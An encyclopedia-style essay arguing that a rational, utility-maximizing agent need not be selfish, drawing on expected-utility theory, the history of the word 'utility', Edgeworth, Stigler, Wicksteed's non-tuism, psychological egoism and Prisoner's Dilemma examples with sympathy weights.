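# Utility maximization and self-interest in rational choice and in AI agents

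## What a utility function is

In economics, decision theory and game theory, a rational agent is one that maximizes a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Economists describe consumers and firms this way, and computer scientists do the same for artificial agents. A rational agent need not be selfish, though people who meet the idea often conclude that it must be, since it always maximizes its own utility. The function is the agent's "own" in the sense that it records that agent's ranking of outcomes, and the ranking may depend on what happens to other people, or to things the agent will never see.

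Professional economists also confuse utility maximization with self-interest. In *Rational != Self-interested*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) objects to a passage by the economist Chris House, who wrote that choices in economic theory "are guided by self-interest" and then described utility maximization as "a purely subjective assessment of well-being". Gelman replies that self-interest concerns ends and rationality concerns means, so either can occur without the other. Investing in index funds after weighing the alternatives is rational and self-interested, while day trading on tips from dubious websites is self-interested but irrational. Giving thousands of dollars to a charity on the advice of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, is rational and altruistic, while running into a burning building to save a goldfish with two days to live is altruistic but irrational.

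One can still save the slogan by defining "selfish" as "utility-maximizing". Gelman replies that the word would then apply to everything, making it as useless as "red" would be if every object were red. We would still need another word for people who care about their own welfare or gains and give no weight to other people's, which is what "selfish" ordinarily means.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

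A preference is an agent's ranking of two options. One can know that a woman prefers the train to the bus without knowing why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats a preference as a comparative judgment that one option is more desirable or choice-worthy than another. It begins with two conditions on rational preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or regards them as equally good. They are transitive if an agent who likes Y at least as much as X, and Z at least as much as Y, also likes Z at least as much as X.

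The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it can be led through a series of trades that loses her money. Suppose she likes Y at least as much as X and Z at least as much as Y, yet strictly prefers X to Z. If she holds X, she will swap it for Y, swap Y for Z, and then pay a small sum to get X back. She then has X again but less money, and a trader can repeat the cycle. The argument does not depend on her being selfish, because a famine relief fund would lose money in the same way if she were spending it.

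Completeness is more doubtful, especially when preferences extend beyond the agent's own affairs. Two investment portfolios are easy enough to compare. The encyclopedia's hard case is a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers think a reasonable person may have no ranking of these outcomes.

When there are finitely many options, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Such a function is *ordinal*, meaning that only the order of its numbers matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* assigns three bundles of goods the utilities 3, 2 and 1, and then 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. Both lists represent the same preferences, and neither measures a quantity of anything. Outcomes can include more than goods and money. In the Internet Encyclopedia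 of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the consequence of a game can be a cash prize, being the winner, or feeling guilt, and the theory considers only how each player evaluates it.

### Expected utility and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Ordinal numbers are too weak for choices under risk. There the standard rule is to maximize *expected utility*, the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry but having to carry an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, their order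 would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Because the advice depends on the size of the gaps between the numbers, those gaps need a meaning.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in 1944. Their method measures how much an agent prefers one thing to another by the risks she would accept to get it. They consider preferences over lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities, and they require these preferences to be complete and transitive. They add two further axioms:

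- **Continuity.** If the agent ranks Y between X and Z, there is some lottery between X and Z that she regards as exactly as good as Y.
- **Independence.** If she likes Y at least as much as X, then she likes a given chance of Y, with Z otherwise, at least as much as the same chance of X, with Z otherwise. The part that the two lotteries share makes no difference.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. Any other function whose expected value gives the same ranking has the form k·u + m, where k is a positive constant and m is any constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree. So it is meaningful to say that the gap between two outcomes is twice the gap between two others,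 but a utility of 40 means nothing on its own, and one person's utilities are not comparable with another's.

People dispute both of the added axioms. Continuity seems to imply that a person would accept some small chance of death for 10 dollars. Many people deny that they would, yet they would cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill. The French economist Maurice Allais raised the problem with independence, which can be shown with a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain 2,400 dollars to a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34 and 2,400 dollars on the rest. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, the same people often prefer 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34 to 2,400 dollars on tickets 1 to 34. Only the payoff on tickets 35 to 100 has changed, and it is the same for both options in each choice. The pair of preferences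 therefore violates independence, and no utility function represents it by expected value. Since all the prizes go to the chooser, even a thoroughly selfish person can fail to maximize expected utility.

The four axioms constrain how an agent's preferences fit together but not what they are about, so X, Y and Z can stand for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that describes the walker states that the theory does not require selfish or self-interested preferences, and that someone can prefer giving to charity over lavish dinners, or prefer losing his own life to letting his child die.

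*The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a forum post, distinguishes utility functions that depend only on the signals a mind receives, such as pleasure minus pain, from functions of the world, such as the number of living humans. One argument for bringing self-interest back in is that the outside world can affect a decision only through the state of the decider's mind, so a person can really choose only between anticipated experiences. But this confuses what produces a choice with what the choice is about. A man who buys life insurance acts on his present beliefs, and those beliefs concern what will happen to his family after he dies, when he will have no experiences.

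### The stranger and the ten pounds

As an example of the theorem, suppose a woman faces three possible outcomes. In *a*, a stranger gets 10 pounds. In *b*, she gets 10 pounds herself. In *c*, nobody gets anything. She prefers *a* to *b* because the stranger needs the money more than she does, and she prefers *b* to *c*.

We can find her utilities by setting u(a) = 1 for the best outcome and u(c) = 0 for the worst. We then ask which lottery between *a* and *c* she considers exactly as good as *b*. Suppose it is the one with a 60% chance of *a* and a 40% chance of *c*. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so u(b) = 0.6.

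These numbers also predict her other choices. Offered a choice between 10 pounds for certain and a 70% chance that the stranger gets 10 pounds, she gives up her own money, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. If the stranger's chance is only 50%, she keeps it. So she does care about her own gain, and the 0.6 shows how she weighs it against the stranger's. Multiplying the utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 11 and 5, which predict the same choices, since 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 is again 11. The 1 assigned to *a* marks that outcome's place in her ranking, not how much the stranger gains.

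She satisfies every axiom, maximizes expected utility, and is not selfish. A neighbour who cares only about money in her own pocket would have u(b) = 1 and u(a) = u(c) = 0, and would also satisfy the axioms.

A utility function cannot establish that someone is generous, either. Another woman might rank the outcomes the same way and accept the same odds because she enjoys the stranger's gratitude, even though she doesn't care about the stranger. Her utility function would match the first woman's, though their reasons differ.

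### Utility and welfare

People are tempted to read self-interest into utility numbers because they think utility measures *welfare*, or how well a person's life goes for that person. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, traces the confusion to two uses of the word. When economists judge policies, they often combine people's "utilities", meaning each person's welfare. When they explain behaviour, "utility" means the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, which need not be connected to her welfare. Many economists then link the two by assuming that a person prefers one option to another exactly when it would make her better off.

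Since u(a) is greater than u(b), that assumption implies that the woman with the 10 pounds makes her own life go better if the stranger gets the money than if she does. That may be true if she enjoys giving. But her reason was the stranger's need, and the assumption treats her generosity as a benefit to herself without any evidence about how her life goes.

Even if a person prefers only what is good for her, her von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities need not measure how good it is. Broome points out that if they did, risk to her welfare would never be bad in itself. One unit of benefit for certain would be exactly as good for her as an even chance of two units or none. Broome calls this assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, and finds it implausible because the certain benefit may well be better.

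The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could replace the von Neumann-Morgenstern numbers with their squares and describe the same behaviour as maximizing the expected value of the square root. The woman's utilities would then be 1, 0.36 and 0, and every prediction about her would be the same. The original scale is convenient for stating the rule, but Arrow wrote that the theorem "has nothing to do with welfare considerations". John Harsanyi, another economist, disagreed and took the numbers to express how much importance people attach to their various needs and interests, which would give them a place in ethics. Broome thinks Harsanyi relied on an argument that gets its force from the word "utility" itself, although he had a better one available. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied any normative significance to the cardinal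 scale, on which the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter. Broome holds that they never made the point clear.

### How the word changed its meaning

In plain English, utility means usefulness. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness" for the party whose interest is considered. That party could be an individual or a whole community, so his definition did not make utility selfish. But he also held that pain and pleasure determine everything we do, so the word became associated with a psychological theory as well.

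W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition of utility into economics in the 1870s. According to Broome's *'Utility'* (1999), the word's meaning then shifted from an object's tendency to produce good to the good it produces. A loaf of bread has utility in Bentham's sense, whereas in the later sense utility belongs to the person who eats the bread and is her own good. Utility still meant pleasure when Francis Edgeworth made self-interest the first principle of economics in 1881.

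Economists then removed the psychology from utility. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued that the theory of demand needs only a consumer's ranking of bundles of goods, with no measure of the pleasure they give. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that economists had no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Soon afterwards John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt demand theory using only rankings. The Mises Institute's *Utility Theory*, a hostile account from the rival Austrian school, complains that they discarded marginal utility, the utility of one more unit of a good, along with measurement.

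In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and tied utility to choices instead of to anything in the mind. Economists call this approach revealed preference, and some later used it to defend the theory against its critics. On this definition, which became standard in the 1950s, an agent's utility is whatever her behaviour suggests she consistently acts to make more probable. This makes "agents maximize their utility" a tautology, as its users intend, and the statement applies to bees, firms and countries as well as to people.

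The older sense of utility is still in use. The 2012 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory explains Samuelson's definition carefully, but a few lines earlier it introduces utility as a ranking of "subjective welfare", and it later describes rational players as ordering outcomes by their contribution to their own welfare. A reader who understands "utility" in Bentham's sense will mistake Samuelson's definition of agency for a finding that everyone is out for their own happiness.

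## The view that rational agents pursue their own interest

Some economists have assumed that people pursue their own happiness, at least when they trade. Edgeworth wrote in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) that "the first principle of Economics is that every agent is actuated only by self ...". He did not intend this as a verdict on human nature, though it is easy to read that way. Amartya Sen later opened his criticism of economic theory with Edgeworth's sentence.

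### What Edgeworth claimed

Edgeworth, who still used "utility" to mean pleasure, imagined an instrument, the hedonimeter, that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment. An agent who maximized his utility in this sense was by definition pursuing his own happiness.

But Edgeworth confined the principle to economics, where he distinguished two kinds of action. In "war" an agent acts without the consent of the people he affects, like a general moving troops or a dealer undercutting a rival. In "contract" he acts with their consent, as when workers, capitalists and a manager agree how to share what they produce. Edgeworth thought rational action could be "self-interested or benevolent", and another part of the book concerns agents who all aim at the greatest total happiness.

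Edgeworth placed actual people between pure egoism and pure utilitarianism. He thought that a man in a calm moment gives his neighbour's happiness a fraction of the weight he gives his own, and that the fraction shrinks with social distance. He called the typical man of his century "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian". He still assumed pure self-interest in war and trade because he doubted that moral considerations had any appreciable force there.

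In a footnote, Edgeworth worked out what happens when the parties to a bargain are not purely self-interested. Let P be the pleasure of one party and Π the pleasure of the other. A self-interested first party maximizes P. A sympathetic one maximizes P + λΠ, where λ is what Edgeworth called a coefficient of effective sympathy, and the second party may likewise maximize Π + μP. The agreements the two could settle on are those from which no change would suit both, and Edgeworth called this set the contract curve. He found that sympathy cuts off the ends of the curve but does not otherwise move it.

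Suppose that two people have 100 pounds to divide, and that each one's pleasure is the square root of the pounds she receives. λ and μ are the weights they give to each other's pleasure, relative to their own. If both weights are zero, as in Edgeworth's "first principle", both people are selfish and could settle on any division, because every change hurts one of them. If both weights are ½, the first person would like to keep 80 pounds and let the other have 20, since √80 + ½√20 is about 11.2, while keeping everything gives only 10. The second would like the reverse, so they disagree only about divisions between those two points. If both weights are 1, both people want 50 pounds each, because that gives the greatest total pleasure.

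### Stigler's defence

The Chicago economist George Stigler wanted to apply the principle of self-interest much more widely. In *Smith's Travels on the Ship of State*, Stigler (1971) called Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* a palace "erected upon the granite of self-interest". Nine years later, in lectures at Harvard, he extended the principle to marriage, crime, religion and politics.

Stigler (1980), in *Economics or Ethics?*, rests his defence on a prediction. He expected that if researchers systematically tested people in situations where self-interest conflicts with the values that most people profess, self-interest would prevail most of the time, but not in a number of cases that was "not negligible". Laboratory experiments with money have since tested versions of this prediction. Stigler himself relied on economists' findings on family life, crime and religion. He also faintly recalled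 an experiment in which someone scattered unsealed, stamped envelopes containing small sums of money in the street. More of the envelopes reached their destination when the addressee was a charity, but the finders kept most of the money. Stigler admitted that the experiment gave no information about who the finders were.

Stigler's argument about tariffs is stronger. Economists since Smith had attacked tariffs as mistakes caused by muddled thinking about trade. Stigler found it hard to believe that a simple error could last for centuries at great cost to a landowning class intelligent enough to hire Edmund Burke. He argued that tariffs shift income to groups with political power, so they are "not mistaken for their supporters". Calling every puzzling policy a mistake explains nothing unless one also has a theory of mistakes. An economist who assumes self-interest can at least look for who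 gains.

Stigler treated ideology in the same way. Intellectuals who oppose private enterprise usually attribute their opposition to ethical values, but he pointed out that government spending and regulation employ many of them. Before accepting that people who argue that "small is beautiful" had sacrificed income for their ideals, he wanted evidence that they earned less over long periods than equally talented people who worked for the National Association of Manufacturers.

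Stigler used "self-interest" more broadly than usual. He let a person's utility depend on the welfare of their family and a narrow circle of associates as well as their own. A mother who gives up her career to nurse a sick child is therefore pursuing her self-interest in Stigler's sense, even if her own life goes worse. He drew the boundary there partly because it seemed to fit the facts, and he warned of the "constant temptation" to define utility so that the self-interest hypothesis could never fail. Because his definition leaves out strangers, large anonymous gifts to them are evidence against his hypothesis.

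He did not always keep to it. One reason he gave for expecting self-interest to win was that man is a "utility-maximizing animal", as pigeons and rats apparently are too. This doesn't support the prediction, because someone who gives a fortune to strangers may also be maximizing utility.

### Three claims about self-interest

*Psychological egoism* is a claim about what motivates people. Feinberg's *Psychological Egoism* (1978) defines it as the view that the only thing anyone can desire as an end in itself is his own self-interest. On this view, people do want their friends to be happy, but only as a means to their own happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* points out that pursuing one's own interest need not be selfish in the everyday sense. Going to the dentist, for example, serves one's own welfare but isn't selfish.

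*Rational egoism*, as the term is used here, is the claim that only an agent's own welfare gives her reasons to act. This is stronger than the principle Korsgaard (2000) describes in *The Myth of Egoism*, which directs a rational agent to maximize the satisfaction of his own desires and interests. Korsgaard notes that some philosophers think following this principle amounts to pursuing one's own happiness or one's own good. But satisfying a desire may do nothing for a person's own good, as with the woman who wanted the stranger to have the 10 pounds.

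Economists can also use self-interest as a *modelling assumption*, claiming only that treating people as self-interested gives good predictions in some area of life.

Any of these claims can be true when the others are false. If rational egoism is true and psychological egoism is false, then generous people exist and are making a mistake. If both are false, an economist may still predict the price of wheat well by assuming that farmers care only about their incomes, even though many of them are saving for their children. Edgeworth made the modelling assumption but rejected psychological egoism, since he thought most people are impure egoists. Stigler held that people are self-interested most of the time, in his wide sense, and that the assumption works almost everywhere, but neither he nor Edgeworth showed that a generous person is irrational.

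### Non-tuism

The example of the farmers suggests that economics may need only a weaker assumption. In *The Commonsense of Political Economy* (1910), Wicksteed argued that the mark of a business relation is "non-tuism", from the Latin *tu*, "you". When I do business with you, I further your purposes, but not for your sake. The relation, Wicksteed wrote, "potentially includes every one but you", so I may be doing it for anyone else.

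He gave the example of a housewife who buys potatoes at a market and serves them at home. It would be absurd to call her selfish at the stall and unselfish at the table, because she is thinking of her family in both places. The stallkeeper is just not one of the people she is providing for. Similarly, when Paul of Tarsus made tents in Corinth, he worked to avoid being a burden to the churches, not to enrich himself, and he probably didn't think much about what his customers wanted the tents for.

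Trustees show most clearly how far non-tuism is from selfishness. Wicksteed observed that they often drive harder bargains for an estate in which they have no stake than they would for themselves. They do this for an unselfish reason. They could go easy on a buyer they liked if the money were their own, but as trustees they would be giving away somebody else's.

Wicksteed considered the objection that a businessman in the middle of a deal is rarely thinking of a ward, a family or a charity, and so must be thinking only of himself. He replied that the businessman is thinking about the bargain, not himself, much as a chess player thinks about the next move, and nobody calls a chess player selfish for protecting his king. To know whether the businessman is selfish, we would have to look at his whole life and at what he does with the money.

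Wicksteed didn't think that people are always non-tuistic, that is, unconcerned with the interests of those they trade with. A housewife may buy from a man because his child has a dimpled smile or because he is good to his old mother. Wicksteed thought it legitimate to study the economic relation separately, but he rejected, even as a first approximation, the hypothesis that it ever operates alone.

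David Gauthier (1982) argued in *No Need for Morality* that a perfectly competitive market does not need morality. Once trading in such a market has finished, each person has done as well as she can given what the others do, and nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. John Rawls had described people as taking no interest in one another's interests. Gauthier replied that the market only requires people to be unconcerned with those they trade with, as Wicksteed had proposed.

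In the same passage, however, Gauthier also required that each person's utility depend only on the goods she consumes and the services she provides. The housewife satisfies Wicksteed's condition but not this one, because she cares what her children eat. Gauthier added this requirement because, if one person's utility depends on another's, a trade can affect someone who is not a party to it. The result that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse may then fail. Non-tuism is enough to describe how traders bargain, but not to establish that result.

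Later writers have sometimes missed the distinction between non-tuism and self-interest. Moore, in *Gauthier contractarian morality*, describes the agent of Gauthier's 1986 book *Morals by Agreement* as "self-interested (non-tuist)", as if the two words meant the same. Hubin (1991), in *Non-tuism*, found a similar slip in Gauthier's own suggestion that someone with no interest in her fellows must not care what happens to her property after her death. Hubin pointed out that she might still want her land to stay a forest, since taking no interest in other people does not mean taking an interest only in oneself. Hubin also thought that Gauthier should drop non-tuism. Gauthier hoped to show that people have reason to obey moral rules, and Hubin thought that a bargain among imaginary people who lack our concerns does not give us one. Gauthier had tentatively given the assumption a smaller role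 in 1988.

### "My own desires"

One argument would make all these distinctions unnecessary. I always act because of my own desires. So I am always trying to satisfy my own desires, which means I am always seeking something for myself. The same is true of everybody, so everybody is selfish. In terms of utility, the function I maximize is mine, so it serves me.

Feinberg replied that the argument draws a claim about human psychology from a tautology, which cannot support it. Every voluntary action trivially has a motive belonging to the agent, but the egoist needs to show that the motive is always selfish. Whether a motive is selfish depends on what it aims at, not on whose it is. If belonging to the agent made a motive selfish, people could act unselfishly only by acting without any motive.

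In the 1720s, the Anglican bishop Butler had already distinguished self-love, each person's general desire for his own happiness, from the many particular affections and appetites that aim at external things (*Five Sermons*). When a man who loves his daughter wants her to recover from a fever, the desire is his own, but its object is her recovery.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism compares two soldiers facing a live grenade. One throws himself on it to save the others, and the other pushes someone else onto it. If doing what one most desires is enough to make an act selfish, the two soldiers are equally selfish, and the word is useless, as Gelman said.

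The egoist can give up this argument and point to pleasure instead. People usually feel pleased when they get what they want, so perhaps pleasure is what they wanted all along. Feinberg answered with an analogy from William James. An ocean liner burns coal throughout its voyage, but that is not the purpose of the voyage. Feinberg then discussed a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which Abraham Lincoln stopped a coach to pull some piglets out of the mud while their mother squealed. Lincoln told his companion that this was "the very essence of selfishness", because he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day. Feinberg asked how saving the pigs could have given Lincoln peace of mind if he had not already cared about them.

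This is a good reply, but it is not decisive, because we can't tell from the story what Lincoln wanted. The squealing could have bothered him as a car alarm bothers someone trying to sleep, in which case he might have been just as satisfied if the coach had carried him out of earshot and he had forgotten the sow. If that would not have satisfied him, he wanted the pigs to be safe.

Spite is a harder case for the egoist because people ruin themselves to harm an enemy. Feinberg credited Butler with first noticing that this malice is no more selfish than kindness. Butler regretted that people are not more selfish than they are. Someone who acts from spite maximizes his own utility, but his motive is neither self-interested nor generous.

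### What remains of the view

One form of psychological egoism survives the reply. It holds that people deceive themselves about their motives, so a donor who believes she is helping the poor may really want gratitude or a good opinion of herself. Feinberg conceded that this argument contains no logical mistake, but he knew of no evidence that self-deception is at work in every apparently unselfish act, as the argument requires. The Stanford entry discusses another defence, that infants have only self-regarding desires and come to want other things because those things first satisfied them. Even if this is true, adults who now want those other things as ends in themselves are no longer egoists. Stigler's prediction is easier to defend than psychological egoism because he allowed for exceptions.

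Someone can also still hold rational egoism, the view that only her own welfare gives her reasons to act. But she cannot support it by pointing out that rational agents maximize their own utility, because the woman who would rather a stranger had the 10 pounds does that as well. In *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, LaFollette distinguishes having an interest in something from acting from self-interest. A wife may make her husband feel cherished because she wants him to be happy, or because she wants something from him. In both cases she pursues an interest of her own, but she acts from self-interest only in the second. A rational egoist who objects to the first motive therefore needs a separate argument that the husband's happiness gives his wife no reason to act.

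The modelling assumption holds up best, provided that economists assume no more than the problem requires. To predict how strangers will bargain, they often need to assume only that neither cares about the other's gains. For example, an economist can correctly predict that a trustee will hold out for the highest price without knowing who will get the money. To predict how people will vote, give or bring up children, economists must also assume whom people do care about. Stigler's assumption that this concern is limited to family and friends is one such guess.

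## The view that a utility function only records preferences

Many economists avoid such guesses by taking people's preferences as given. On their view a utility function records what a person prefers, whatever that is, so calling her a utility maximizer leaves open whether she is selfish. Robbins (1932) wrote that the people in an economist's theory can be "pure egoists, pure altruists, pure ascetics, pure sensualists", and that most are probably mixtures.

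Robbins described a customer who, like Wicksteed's housewife, cares about the person she buys from, and stays with her baker even when a competitor's loaf is a little cheaper. Her concern for him affects how she ranks her options, and the economist takes that ranking as given. When economists assume that a buyer always goes to the cheapest seller, they leave out this concern to simplify the analysis. Robbins called the resulting figure, Economic Man, an "expository device" that economists use at one stage of an argument and do not need in the end.

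Economists can still predict what people will do without specifying their motives. Robbins supposed that a government pays a small bounty on some article that many firms compete to produce. Economists predict that output will rise, without assuming that the producers care only about money. Before the bounty, each producer had balanced the money against everything else he liked or disliked about the work. If money counts for anything with him, the bounty tips the balance towards producing more. Robbins allowed that a very small bounty might have no effect, because people may not respond to a change of a penny or two.

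John Harsanyi also held that a utility function is only a convenient way to represent preferences. He noted that economists still say a rational person maximizes her utility, but that since Pareto and Hicks this has not implied that she seeks happiness.

### Payoffs in a game

Game theorists study situations in which the result of each player's choice depends on what the others choose. They give every possible outcome a number for each player, called a payoff. These payoffs are utilities, so they already reflect whatever the player cares about.

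The British game theorist Ken Binmore has defended this rule for decades. Lehtinen (2011) explains in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that Binmore separates modelling a game from analysing it. The theorist first writes down what the players can do, what they know and how they rank the outcomes, and then works out what they will choose. Affection, guilt and a sense of fairness belong in the first step. If she finds in the second step that Ann will betray Bob, she can't object that Ann is too fond of him, because Ann's payoffs should already reflect her fondness. Lehtinen disagrees with Binmore about much else but accepts this point, and notes that game theorists have always held it.

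The rule matters most for the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the best-known game in the field, which is named after a story about two arrested robbers. Each will serve less time by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will serve less if neither confesses than if both do. The same problem can arise with money. Suppose Ann and Bob must each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 pounds each. If both defect, they get 1 pound each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 pounds and the cooperator gets nothing. These sums are *material payoffs*, which are what the players receive, as distinct from their utility.

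If Ann cares only about her own money, she should defect. She gets 5 pounds instead of 3 if Bob cooperates, and 1 pound instead of nothing if he defects. Bob is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 pound each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Now suppose the players care about each other. Each player's utility is then their own money plus *w* times the other's, where *w* is a weight like Edgeworth's coefficient of sympathy. A selfish player has *w* = 0, and a player who values the other's money as much as her own has *w* = 1.

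If Ann expects Bob to defect, her utility is 0 + 5w if she cooperates and 1 + w if she defects. Cooperating gives her more utility when w is more than 1/4, because she gives up 1 pound and Bob gets 4 more.

If she expects Bob to cooperate, her utility is 3 + 3w if she cooperates and 5 if she defects. Cooperating is better when w is more than 2/3, because she now gives up 2 pounds and Bob gets only 3 more. Ann's utility for each outcome, at four different weights, is as follows:

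| Outcome | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann defects, Bob cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Ann cooperates, Bob defects | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

If Ann gives Bob's payoff a weight of 0.2, she is not selfish, since she would give up a pound if Bob got more than 5 pounds as a result. But she still defects whatever Bob does, so we can't conclude from her defection that she doesn't care about him.

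At 0.5 Ann does best to defect if Bob cooperates and to cooperate if he defects. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If Ann expects Bob to cooperate with probability p, her expected utility is 2.5 + 2p from cooperating and 1.5 + 3.5p from defecting, so she cooperates when p is less than 2/3.

With a weight of 0.8, Ann cooperates whatever she expects Bob to do. If Bob has the same weight, he does too, and each of them gets 3 pounds. Both are still maximizing their own utility, as the selfish players were. But although the sums of money are the same, they are no longer playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, because in that game each player gets more utility from defecting, whatever the other does.

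If the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are utilities, rational players therefore defect. This follows from the definition of the game and the assumption that players maximize expected utility, so Binmore (2015) is right to call the analysis "trivial" in *Why all the fuss?*. The result does not show that people will defect when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 pounds. To predict that, an economist must also assume that they care little enough about each other's money. An experimenter can set the sums on offer but cannot control how much the players care about each other's money.

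Caring about each other does not always get people out of the dilemma. Suppose Ann and Bob each weight the other's money at 0.8, and each can give up 9 pounds so that the other gets 10. Ann values Bob's 10 pounds as much as 8 of her own, so she keeps her 9 whatever he does. Bob does the same, and they each miss a gain of 1 pound. The philosopher Tilley argues more generally that altruists can face a Prisoner's Dilemma, although he describes one kind of altruism that would prevent it.

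The dilemma can arise even between people who want nothing for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that members of a group who rationally pursue any goals may each achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally. If Ann and Bob were trustees of different charities and each cared only about what their own charity received, the original sums would still put them in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

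### Revealed preference

So far Ann's utilities have represented something in her mind. Economists who follow Samuelson start with her choices instead and treat her preferences as a summary of them. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, describes the difference as whether preference or choice is the basic concept.

A utility function can summarize a person's choices only if they are consistent. The usual condition is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which says that if she chooses X when she could have had Y, she never chooses only Y when she could have had X. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (Hausman 2023) sets out the theorem that economists draw on. If a person's choices from every set of options satisfy the weak axiom, she always chooses whatever ranks highest in some complete and transitive ranking. She therefore acts as if she were maximizing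 a utility function, even if she has never thought about one.

Binmore applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. We first ask what Bob would do if he knew that Ann had cooperated. If he would defect, we give that outcome a higher number than mutual cooperation. We then ask what he would do if he knew that Ann had defected, and fill in the other two numbers in the same way. If he would defect in both cases, Binmore argues, a consistent Bob will defect whatever he guesses about Ann. On this account, defecting has the higher utility because Bob would defect, and Binmore calls the reverse explanation, that Bob defects because defecting has the higher utility, the "causal utility fallacy".

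If Binmore is right, a utility function can't be a selfish motive, because it isn't a motive of any kind. Hausman rejects revealed preference but agrees with Binmore on this point. People want things like good health or a faster internet connection, and utility is not a further thing they want.

Hausman's main objection to revealed preference is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive, so he could have eloped with her. If his choices defined his preferences, he would have preferred death to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd. Similarly, if Ann defects, nobody could tell from her choice alone whether she is selfish or has a weight of 0.5 and feels sure that Bob will cooperate.

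Games raise a further difficulty, because each player ranks outcomes that only another player can choose between. Hausman's example is from *Pride and Prejudice*, where Darcy proposes to Elizabeth and she turns him down. To model this as a game, one must know that Darcy prefers that she accept. But only Elizabeth can make that choice, so Darcy cannot reveal his preference by making it.

Binmore answers by asking what people would choose if they had the chance. Hausman replies that this gives up the reason for starting from choices, which was that we can observe them. We can't observe how King Charles would choose if he could decide whether the United States stays in NATO, and we have no better evidence about that than about what he prefers.

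Lehtinen objects to the imagined choices for another reason. In the actual game Bob does not know what Ann has done, so asking what he would do if he knew puts him in a different game. If that is allowed, we may as well ask him to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and he would choose mutual cooperation. Lehtinen still thinks that a rational Bob defects. Take the four numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 as his utilities, and let p be the probability that Ann cooperates. Defecting gives him an expected utility of 4p + 1 and cooperating gives him 3p, which is always less. But this argument assumes that Bob maximizes expected utility, so cooperating in a true Prisoner's Dilemma would be irrational but not impossible by definition.

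Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use "behaviourism" for the view that preferences merely redescribe what people do. They defend the opposite view, "mentalism", on which preferences are as real as electrons, although we can't observe either directly. The claim that a utility function only records preferences is compatible with mentalism. If Ann's ranking is a fact about her mind, her utility function records that fact, and her preferences can still be about anything. So the objections to revealed preference don't support the idea that utility maximizers are selfish.

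### Whether the theory has any content

A more serious objection is that the formal view makes the theory empty. If any choice counts as maximizing utility, nothing a person does could show that she fails to maximize it. Calling this "self-interest" makes everyone an egoist by definition, a move Gelman rejected in *Rational != Self-interested*.

Some defenders accept much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who follow Samuelson should regard game theory as a branch of mathematics. Observations could not refute it, but only show that it is of little help in describing people. Sugden (1991) discusses economists who say that rationality is just consistency, and that choices are consistent when some theory can predict them. He points out that this makes the phrase "rational-choice theory" a tautology, because every theory of choice has to assume some consistent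 pattern.

The usual reply is that consistency rules some things out. Several choices together can show that Ann fails to maximize utility, though no single choice can. Hausman notes that, under the theory, Peter is not irrational for preferring a side serving of mouse droppings to one of carrots unless he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy and knows what mouse droppings would do to him.

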